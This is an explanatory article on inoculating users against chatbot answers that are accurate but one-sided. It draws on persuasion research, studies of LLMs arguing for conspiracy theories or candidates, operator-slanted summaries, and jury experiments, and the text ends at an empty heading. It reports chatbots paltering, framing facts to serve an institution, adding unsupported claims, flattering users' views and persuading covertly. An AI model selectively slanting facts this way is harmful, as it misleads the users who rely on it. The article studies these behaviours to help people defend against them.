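# Can users be inoculated against one-sided but accurate chatbot answers?

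## One-sided accurate answers and the idea of inoculation

In persuasion research, inoculation means preparing people to resist a later attempt to change their minds. They are warned that the attempt is coming and shown a weakened form of it with a rebuttal. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s and took the name from vaccination. Researchers now use it mainly to prepare people for misinformation before they encounter it, which they call prebunking. Most of their lessons deal with false claims. But a chatbot can also mislead someone by giving only the facts that favour one side, and whether the same lessons help with that is an open question.

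In an invented example, a man with a sore knee asks a chatbot whether a certain supplement is worth buying. The chatbot replies that in a twelve-week trial 60 per cent of the people who took it reported less pain, that side effects were rare, and that pharmacies sell it without a prescription. All of this is true, but the trial also had a second group who took dummy tablets, and 59 per cent of them reported less pain too. Anyone who knew this would conclude that the supplement has almost no effect on pain. The man has no reason to suspect that there was a second group, so he buys the tablets.

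### True statements and false impressions

The chatbot could have misled the man in other ways. It could have told him falsely that the supplement rebuilds cartilage, which a quick check would have exposed. Or he could have mentioned hearing that it rebuilds cartilage, and the chatbot could have gone straight on to the dose without correcting him. That would be pure omission, because he already held the false belief and the reply would have left it in place.

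*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from omission because it is active, though it often involves omission too. In the paper's example, a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate for a job tells her, accurately, that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest came for interviews. She concludes that she has serious rivals. Rogers and colleagues expected paltering to work about as well as lying, because listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. In their negotiation experiments, people who paltered did about as well for themselves as people who lied. The palterers also thought better of their own conduct than their targets did. Targets judged them more harshly when the misleading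 statement answered a direct question, as nearly every chatbot reply does.

Those experiments warrant caution because one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of falsified data in other papers. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the data behind this paper, three of the other four say that Gino helped collect data for only one pilot study.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers defined paltering more strictly, as saying truthful things while "knowingly" leading the listener to a false conclusion. "Knowingly" is hard to apply to chatbots because people disagree about whether a language model knows anything in that sense, and its answer can mislead a user either way. It is more useful to define the problem by the answer and its effect. A one-sided accurate answer makes only true statements but leaves out evidence that would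 change a fair reader's conclusion. A misleading answer leads a fair reader to a conclusion the full evidence does not support, whether or not its individual statements are true.

Some researchers use the word misinformation only for factual errors, and by that definition the reply about the supplement would not count. van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They include anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", whatever its source or intention. Their example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it implied that the vaccine caused the death, for which there was no evidence at the time. The story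 became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

A balanced answer represents the available evidence in proportion, which need not mean giving each side equal space. Cook (2019) notes that the journalistic norm of covering both sides often gives climate contrarians the same weight as climate scientists, and that such coverage makes the public think scientists agree less than they do. For the supplement, a balanced reply could be a single unfavourable sentence saying that people who took the tablets did no better than people who took a placebo.

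### Where slanted answers come from

The obvious possible source of one-sided answers is the operator, the company or institution that deploys the chatbot and writes its standing instructions. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how an institution's aim affects a model's account of fixed facts. It used 160 scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and law, each with six facts stipulated as true, three in favour of the institution's aim and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts for the decision-maker, once under a neutral instruction and once in an institutional role with an objective such as raising enrolment.

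Giannouris and colleagues gave each model a list of six items and asked for a summary. Under the institutional aim, the models still included 98.9 per cent of the favourable facts and 98.5 per cent of the adverse ones, but the order and wording changed. A favourable fact came ahead of an adverse one more often, by about 11 percentage points on average, and all 12 configurations described the facts in terms kinder to the institution, the sort of change that turns a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". So an answer can mislead while leaving nothing out. The high inclusion rates are less reassuring than they look, however, because a missing item is conspicuous in a summary of a six-item list. A chatbot that answers an open question has to leave out nearly everything it could have mentioned, and the study's scores do not measure that choice.

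Users can also prompt a slanted answer themselves. Someone who asks why a supplement is good for knees has asked for one side, and a reply that simply answers the question will give only that side. Some models also lean towards whatever view the user has expressed, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user says that he has already ordered the tablets and feels hopeful, such a model will give him reasons for hope. Most warnings against persuasion are about a manipulator, and there isn't one in either case.

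### McGuire's experiments

McGuire began with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, which he called cultural truisms. He supposed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has never heard a word against brushing their teeth is therefore very confident but defenceless, like a person who grew up in a germ-free environment and is then exposed to a virus. A supportive defence tries to protect the belief by giving more reasons for it, while a refutational defence mentions some arguments against it and rebuts them.

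In their first experiment (1961), McGuire and Papageorgis gave students a refutational defence, a supportive defence or none, and a few days later had them read a strong attack on the belief. The refutational defence protected the belief best. Their paper gave too little statistical detail to show by how much, so Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the study with 679 Dutch students and two truisms, one on the benefits of antibiotics and one on investment in education. On a 15-point scale, belief fell after the attack by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations, by 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and by 2.22 among those who had read neither. The refutations prevented a little over a third of the fall, and the supporting arguments prevented none of it. The results differed by topic, and on antibiotics alone the inoculated students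 did not do significantly better than the untreated ones.

A further experiment goes deeper into what the defence covers. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, told 168 students at the University of Illinois that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read messages of about 600 words on four health truisms and underlined the main point of each paragraph, which disguised the persuasion and made them read closely. Some attacks used the very arguments that the defence had rebutted and others used new ones. These are the average beliefs, on the same kind of scale, for students who read any defence before the attack:

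| What the students read | Belief afterwards (15 = full agreement) |
|---|---|
| Neither defence nor attack | 12.44 |
| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutation, then attack with the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutation, then attack with new arguments | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack with new arguments | 11.25 |

Refutation alone gave nearly full protection against the arguments it had dealt with and none against the others. Adding supporting arguments recovered about half of the loss. Earlier experiments had found that refutation did protect against new arguments, but McGuire pointed out that they had left two days or a week between defence and attack. He guessed that a refutation unsettles people enough that they look for reasons of their own, and that this takes time. Supporting arguments had raised belief the most before any attack, to 13.48,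 yet protected it least, so evaluators can infer little about people's resistance to an argument from how sure they feel straight after a lesson.

Later researchers describe the treatment as having two components, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is the recognition that one's position is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. Refutational preemption means raising and answering counterarguments, which gives people material for that defense and shows them how to answer. In *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, Compton (2021) distinguishes threat, which people feel, from a forewarning, which is text that may or may not produce it. Encountering a counterargument can also produce threat. When a message contains both a forewarning and refutations, the forewarning seems to account for most of the threat. But more threat does not bring more resistance, and Compton suggests that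 people need only enough to start the process.

McGuire doubted that all of this would carry over to controversial subjects, where people already know that others disagree. He expected supporting arguments to do better there, and thought people might even avoid refutations that reminded them of the case against their views. Researchers had nonetheless moved on to contested issues by the late 1980s, and truisms are now hard to find. When Fransen and colleagues piloted McGuire's original truisms, none reached the level of agreement they had in his studies. People mostly ask chatbots about contested or undecided issues.

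### Issues, techniques and bare warnings

van der Linden and colleagues sort today's inoculations into two types. Issue-based inoculation rebuts a particular claim or story in advance. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation that recurs across topics, such as a logical fallacy or an appeal to emotion. For the man with the sore knee, an issue-based message would tell him that sellers of this supplement quote a 60 per cent success rate and that dummy tablets did as well. A technique-based lesson would teach him, with examples from other products, to ask what happened to the people who did not get the treatment. A label on the chat window saying that the chatbot may give only one side would be a forewarning, with no training in what to do about it.

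Researchers disagree about whether a technique lesson is still inoculation in McGuire's sense. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, present it as a broader vaccine that avoids the need for a separate message on every topic. Fransen and colleagues object that it drops the component that made inoculation effective. McGuire's treatments were always about the topic of the coming attack, and they led people to build up their own case. A lesson on manipulation teaches people to recognise a suspect message, but a person may recognise one and still change their beliefs because of it. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, are more permissive. They distinguish inoculation from ordinary literacy training by whether it elicits enough threat, and exposure to manipulative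 strategies can do that.

The objection is serious, but nobody can write refutations in advance for every question a user might type. If inoculation is to help against one-sided answers in general, it will have to be technique-based. Technique-based inoculation has a respectable record against false news, but it is less like the experiments that made the theory well known.

Reviews of bare warnings have reached more mixed conclusions. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a meta-analysis, began from a disagreement among earlier reviewers. One had pooled 12 studies and concluded that warnings make people harder to persuade. Others held that a warning that names the topic and side of a coming message can make people either harder or easier to persuade, depending on its details.

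### Attacks that may be true, beliefs that may be false

McGuire's attacking messages were arguments. One argument against the yearly check-up was that it would overwhelm medical facilities and get in the way of specialisation. Another was that it would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until their routine appointment. Some of this may well be right. The procedure needs a message that challenges a belief, and in principle it works the same way whether the message is false, true or a matter of opinion.

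This evidence applies only partly to accurate answers. McGuire's attacks included details presented as fact, and at the end of the session he told the students that he had written them without necessarily taking the evidence into account. The experiments therefore show that people can learn to resist a one-sided case, but leave open whether they can do so when its facts are sound. A rebuttal of a false claim can simply say that the claim is false, but the 60 per cent figure is correct, so a rebuttal has to supply the missing group or teach the reader to look for it.

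Inoculation theory also applies whether or not the protected belief deserves protection. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year to catch tuberculosis early. Few doctors would now give that advice to a healthy adult in a country where the disease is rare, but McGuire defended it with the same kind of message he used for tooth-brushing. Compton's sample forewarning, which opens with "You have the right position on this issue" and warns that others will try to change the reader's mind, would fit any belief. Ma and colleagues see the classic theory's assumption that people start out with accurate beliefs as a limitation.

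If the man already believes in his supplement, a message could inoculate him against the balanced reply by warning that critics will bring up the dummy tablets and giving him a plausible reason to ignore them. A chatbot selling the supplement could deliver that message. Teaching a general technique, such as asking about the comparison group, carries less of this risk, provided that people apply it to both the seller's figures and the critic's.

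## How chatbots shift opinion with selected facts

Most evidence on chatbot persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers give a language model a side to argue and compare people's opinions before and after a short conversation with it. The models persuade more by supplying facts than by other tactics, such as appealing to the listener's moral values.

In an invented example, a city is about to vote on free buses, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the idea is good. The operator has told the chatbot to win support for free buses, so it gives only facts in their favour. It says that a neighbouring city abolished fares and passenger numbers rose by a third, and that fares there had covered only an eighth of the running costs. It adds ten more such facts, faster than she can check them. When she writes that she mostly cares about traffic jams, it stops discussing the budget and says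 that ten thousand more people a day now travel by bus there. It never urges her to do anything, and its answers read like a reference book. Everything it says is true, but it doesn't tell her that most of the new passengers used to walk or cycle, or that the neighbouring city has as many cars on the road as before.

### How much the facts matter

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the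 two groups.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. Telling it only to be as persuasive as it could shifted opinion by 8.34 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.60 points, the most of any instruction. Two techniques well regarded by campaigners did worse than the basic instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences.

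Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so an instruction could have persuaded people partly by changing something else.

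*Just the Facts* (2026) tests this more directly, using conversations that argue people out of conspiracy theories. When the researchers forbade the chatbot to use evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.81 points. When they let it give facts and counterarguments but removed the instruction to persuade, belief fell by 11.62 points, about as much as with the full persuasive instruction. Replies half the usual length worked about as well. So a chatbot can change someone's mind without being told to, provided that it supplies facts that favour one side. In that experiment the facts supported the truth, but a user who asks for the case for a supplement can also get one-sided facts.

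Using personal data to tailor facts to a person adds little persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues report that giving the model details such as a person's starting opinion, age or party added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Responding to what the person has just written seems to matter more. A 200-word message by the model GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people 3.6 points further. One training method had the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points on open models. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for either tailored or interactive messages over a generic one, so the evidence that conversation adds to persuasion is less settled than the evidence that information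 does.

The claims became less accurate as persuasion rose. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81 per cent of all the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent as accurate when the model was told to use facts and 78 per cent when it was given a different instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

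The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. A model told to make information up also persuaded no better than the same model told to use facts as usual. That second result is weak evidence, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation is that a model pushed to give dozens of facts runs out of accurate ones, and the errors are a by-product. If so, a chatbot with plenty of true facts to choose from would lose little persuasiveness by using only those.

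### Elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported a similar experiment on voters in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American part, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers had told it to be positive, respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge the person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

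Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, put the average effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of it remained a month later. The chatbots moved opponents of their candidate more than supporters. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier campaigns, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to ten points and about one respondent in ten named a different choice afterwards, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The effects also reached double figures on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had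 probably heard much less about that measure than about Harris and Trump by August 2024, so a chatbot's facts may have more influence on people who know little about the subject.

Lin and colleagues coded 27 strategies that the chatbots used, and supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. The chatbots tried to pre-empt objections less often, and doing so was less persuasive. Most of their factual claims were accurate, but across countries and models, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones.

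The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, but it still shifted their opinions. Other experiments hide this aim from participants. The most persuasive instruction in Hackenburg and colleagues' study told the model to persuade with facts without revealing that it was doing so. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used that instruction with a newer model and found that disclosing the aim reduced the persuasive effect.

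### When the model has to be accurate

None of these chatbots was restricted to true claims, and many made false ones. To measure the effect of true facts alone, researchers have to remove the false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came close to doing this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75 and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Most conversations in the first three experiments lasted five or six minutes.

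Those three experiments all used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed and the second used the standard version. The researchers allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, they told the standard version that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker then scored the claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
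|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard, free to invent | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and hardly changed its power to debunk them. Part of the cut came from the 14.8 per cent of conversations in which the model was supposed to argue for the theory but did not. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the model often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by seven or eight points, 64 per cent of the effect of the standard version, which was free to invent claims.

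Costello and colleagues think that the model was paltering, by stressing suggestive facts, dropping context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Their figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. About one claim in 17 was still false, and with around a dozen checkable claims per conversation, many participants will have seen at least one false claim. The model may also have gone along more readily with theories that have some real evidence behind them, which would inflate the 64 per cent figure. Finally, the comparison is between separately recruited samples. People in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two, although the similar debunking effect across experiments suggests that they were about as persuadable.

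After the conversation, a new chatbot rebutted the false claims in the transcript one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. The same method would find no false claims in the free-bus example, where a useful correction would have to add the facts about cyclists and car traffic. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as about as unbiased as the one that debunked them, and they thought its arguments were stronger. If people don't notice a slant when about a quarter of the claims are false, they are unlikely to notice one when all of them are true.

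### Why a policy question may differ

The third experiment tested accuracy rules on participants' conspiracy theories, 91 per cent of which fact-checking classed as false. Few good facts support a false theory, so a model that has to be accurate soon runs short of them or ends up making the opposing case. An accuracy rule would constrain a model much less on a question like free buses, where an advocate and an opponent could each fill an hour with true statements. The experiment therefore doesn't show that accuracy rules solve most of the problem.

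The debunking column is probably the better guide to such questions. The chatbot there had many true facts on its side, and the accuracy instruction barely reduced its effect. Both sides of a contested policy are in roughly the same position. Hackenburg and colleagues did use policy questions, and their results on fabrication support the same conclusion.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on policy questions. People often already know some of the opposing arguments, as McGuire pointed out about controversial subjects, and can bring them to the conversation. They may also hold a view because of values that figures about passenger numbers don't address. It is also harder to show that an answer is misleading when the full evidence supports more than one conclusion. An accurate case for free buses misleads a resident who cares about traffic, but may give a fair picture to someone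 who cares only about poor passengers.

### Working from a fixed set of facts

An accuracy rule also leaves the model free to choose how to present the facts it includes. In the JANUS benchmark, Giannouris and colleagues gave models six stipulated facts and an institutional aim, with no hint of how to reach it. The models left out almost none of the facts, but the more detailed results show how much freedom they still had in presenting them.

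One scenario concerned a family choosing health insurance. Under the neutral instruction, the model ended its summary by warning that the high limit on the family's own payments and the lack of cover outside the insurer's network made costs hard to predict. When its aim was to increase enrolment, it headed the summary "A Smart Choice for Your Family" and described the lack of outside cover as an "Emergency safety net". It also claimed that this restriction kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. So even giving a model a fixed set of facts does not entirely stop it from adding to them.

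Across the benchmark, the average change in wording was equivalent to one sentence in five moving from neutral to favourable. Seven of the 12 model configurations also gave a significantly larger share of their text to the favourable facts. Larger models and those that reason before answering were not reliably more neutral. The distortion was strongest in scenarios about media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero in law for most models, perhaps because legal writing is more cautious. When Giannouris and colleagues told two of the models to keep the practical weight of every fact, the shift in wording shrank by nearly two-thirds.

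Two annotators compared pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. They judged that the institutional version gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56 per cent of the pairs with the highest distortion scores and 14 per cent of those with the lowest. The annotators could see all six facts, whereas the family choosing insurance would see only the summary. The study did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

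### Ordinary conversations

In most of these experiments, the model had been told to take a side. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined what models do without that instruction. The researchers turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with five models. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Of 7,657 model replies, all but three contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 per cent and framing, which means presenting the facts from a particular angle, in 34.3 per cent. Of 372 human replies to the same posts, 63.4 per cent contained at least one technique and 22.6 per cent contained a logical appeal. People relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony than the models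 did.

The near-total figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of 40 techniques includes encouragement, compliments and giving reasons, and it would be hard to write a helpful answer without any of them. The researchers also simulated both sides of each conversation and did not measure belief. Still, the result shows that a persuading chatbot looks much like a helpful one. When the researchers told models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose only to 77.4 per cent, though framing rose by 18.4 percentage points and prompts for the user to reflect nearly disappeared. Many lessons on misinformation teach people to watch for emotional manipulation, but a user who did so would find little to notice in either kind of reply.

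Chatbots may shift opinion less in everyday use than in a conversation openly meant to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this with 3,160 people, who first used a chatbot platform built for the study for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary between people. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved others by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden campaign had little effect because the subject rarely came up.

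This is reassuring about covert political campaigns, but less so about questions that people bring to a chatbot themselves. The man with the sore knee raised the subject of the supplement himself, so he was already in a persuasive conversation.

### Arguing back

People seem to object less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's starting view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds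 more.

People seem not to argue back against AI because they see little point in trying to change its mind. In pilot studies they rated it as harder to persuade than a human, and many explained that it cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance. In McGuire's account, inoculation works by getting people to build up their own arguments, but someone who has learned good counterarguments may still not bother to use them on a chatbot. A lesson might therefore need to explain that the purpose of objecting is to test the answer, whether or not it persuades the chatbot.

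In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent users moved less. These findings come from an exploratory analysis and do not show that using AI teaches people to resist persuasion, since frequent users may differ in other ways.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of experience more directly. People discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the consistently right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, against 38 per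 cent for the consistently right one. Checking would not give people the same warning about selected facts, because the resident who looks up the claims about free buses will find every one of them correct, and may trust the chatbot more next time.

### Selection on its own

A clean test of selection would randomly assign people to a one-sided or a balanced answer, confirm that every claim in both was true, and compare people's opinions afterward. No known trial of a chatbot does all of this. Costello and colleagues came closest, but some false claims remained. Giannouris and colleagues used a fixed set of facts but did not measure opinions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) measured opinions on public spending after conversations with chatbots that gave the same accurate content. The chatbots differed only in the moral values they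 appealed to, so the study tested framing rather than selection.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared a one-sided conversation with no persuasive conversation, rather than with a balanced one, so the large effects they found may not come entirely from one-sidedness. Some of the 10.60 points may come from learning true and relevant things about an issue, and a balanced answer might have moved people part of the way too. The harm done by selection is the difference between where the one-sided answer leaves people and where a balanced one would have left them. On most contested issues, nobody has measured that difference.

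## Why readers do not allow for missing evidence

We can work out exactly how far a one-sided answer misleads in an invented example where the whole record is known. Suppose twenty independent studies have tested whether a herbal tea helps people sleep, with nine in the tea's favour and eleven against. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the tea works, and each unfavourable one halves them. A woman who thinks the tea has an even chance of working asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot accurately describes six of the favourable studies and mentions no others.

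### What six favourable studies are worth

A belief of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1. If the woman had read all twenty studies, nine doublings and eleven halvings would have made the odds 1 to 4, which is 20 per cent. But she has read only six, all favourable. If she makes the mistake called selection neglect, and treats them as all the evidence or as a fair sample of it, she doubles the odds six times, to 64 to 1, and ends up 98 per cent sure that the tea works.

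Now suppose she knows that there are twenty studies, and that the chatbot describes six favourable ones whenever six exist. Its answer then tells her only that at least six of the twenty were favourable. If a favourable result doubles the odds that the tea works and an unfavourable one halves them, each study has a two-in-three chance of a favourable result if the tea works and a one-in-three chance if it doesn't. The chance of at least six favourable results is then 99.98 per cent if the tea works and 70.3 per cent if it doesn't. The first figure is 1.42 times the second, so the odds rise only from 1 to 1 to 1.42 to 1, or about 59 per cent.

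Her reasoning is perfect, but it has taken her only about halfway from 98 per cent to 20. To reach 20 she would need the fourteen studies that the chatbot left out, eleven of which were unfavourable. If she had refused to believe anything the chatbot said, she would have stayed at 50 per cent.

The right allowance for selection also depends on how many studies there are to choose from. If the chatbot always describes six favourable studies when it can, this is how sure a perfect reasoner should be after reading them:

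| Studies that exist | Belief that the tea works |
|---|---|
| 6 | 98% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 50 | 50% |

With fifty studies, a chatbot could almost always find six favourable ones whether or not the tea worked, so hearing about them should not change the woman's belief. Her belief should also depend on how the chatbot selects studies. If she knew that it always described every favourable study, six out of twenty would mean that the other fourteen were unfavourable, and her belief that the tea works should fall below 1 per cent. The same six accurate descriptions can therefore justify almost any degree of belief, depending on how many studies exist and how the chatbot chose among them, and a user rarely knows either.

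*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) suggests "assuming that some relevant information is missing", according to the British Psychological Society. That is sensible advice, but readers who follow it still won't know how much is missing or how strongly the missing information supports the opposite conclusion.

### Jurors who had heard one side

Lawyers sometimes stage a mock trial before the real one, and their clients are often dismayed by how strong the other side's case is, even when they already know roughly what it will be. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) ran four experiments on how people judge a dispute after hearing only one side. In the first, 137 students at San Jose State University read about six legal disputes based on real cases. Some acted as jurors, who read a paragraph of background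 and both sides' arguments and then voted. The rest read the background, either alone or with one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

The researchers told the students with partial information that the jurors had read both sides, and reminded them of this at every case. The missing side was also easy to imagine, because neither side's arguments added facts to the background. In one case, a union representative sued a chain of drugstores for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for insisting on talking to staff on the shop floor. According to the background, the union contract allowed the manager to make him hold these talks elsewhere, so a student who read only the representative's arguments could easily have guessed what the company would argue.

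The students still leaned towards the side they had read. Those who saw only the plaintiff's arguments estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who saw only the defendant's estimated 9.5. Students who had read both sides estimated 11.3.

Everyone also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number of votes. The range averaged 10.4 votes among students who had read one side and 11.1 among those who had read both, so students with less information were slightly more confident, but they were no more accurate. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were off by 4.4 votes on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had read both sides. Students who had read only the defendant's arguments did as well as those who had read both.

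The bias was largest when both sides had persuasive arguments of similar strength. When one side had a much better case, it mattered less which side people had read. This pattern is plausible but tentative, since there were only six cases. It suggests that one-sided answers do the most harm on questions like free buses, where both sides have good arguments.

In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver closing arguments of nearly four minutes. The estimates of those who heard only the plaintiff and those who heard only the defendant differed by 4.9 votes, compared with about 3.6 for the same two cases in writing. The one-sided students again gave narrower ranges, but this time their estimates were not reliably less accurate.

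Brenner and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to the consistency of one-sided information. One side's arguments form a coherent story, which the other side's arguments disrupt. People don't seem to expect hearing the other side to lower their confidence. When the researchers asked students who had read one side whether hearing both would make them more or less confident, 60 per cent said more and 25 per cent said less. A user who feels sure after reading a chatbot's answer may therefore be responding to its consistency.

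### Considering the other side

The last experiment by Brenner and colleagues tested a simple remedy on 149 students at Stanford University. Each student read one side of two cases. Before estimating the jury's vote, half of them rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. This reduced the gap in estimates from 7.1 votes to 2.7 between students who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's.

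On average, the students rated the side they hadn't read as only slightly weaker, at 2.8 on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. They hadn't thought about the other side's case until someone asked, and had not been assuming it was bad.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Students who did not do the exercise leaned unusually far towards the side they had read, about twice as far as students in the first experiment did on the same two cases. The experiment also had no jury to compare the estimates with, so although it shows that people relied less on the side they had read, it only suggests that they became more accurate. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly.

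Older experiments help to explain why the exercise works. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right on 80 per cent of the answers they are 80 per cent sure of. Most people are overconfident. In earlier research, only about 75 per cent of the answers people rated at 90 per cent were right.

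Koriat and colleagues gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For some questions, people first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer. This brought their confidence much closer to their accuracy, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they thought were at least 90 per cent likely to be right.

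A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason improved calibration. After choosing an answer, people wrote a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only a reason against it, written alone, clearly improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people already had one in mind. Writing one of each brought no significant improvement, and the opposing reason was often just a qualification of the supporting one. Asking for the reasons before the answer didn't significantly improve calibration either.

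People also found it hard to argue against their own answer. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

Koriat and colleagues point out a similar pattern in research on hindsight bias, the tendency to feel after an event that one knew it would happen. Urging people to try harder or warning them about the bias did not reduce it, but asking them to write briefly how they would have explained the opposite outcome reduced it greatly. This suggests that people need a specific mental task more than a general instruction to be careful, which matters for designing warnings about chatbots and lessons that build on this exercise.

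People who think harder can still use only what they already know or can guess. Brenner and colleagues' students had all the facts in the background paragraph, and people in Koriat and colleagues' experiments searched their own memories. But the woman asking about the tea can't work out just by thinking that eleven studies went against it. Asking herself how strong the missing evidence might be could bring her down from 98 per cent to around 50 or 60, though only reading it would bring her to 20.

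### Not noticing and not adjusting

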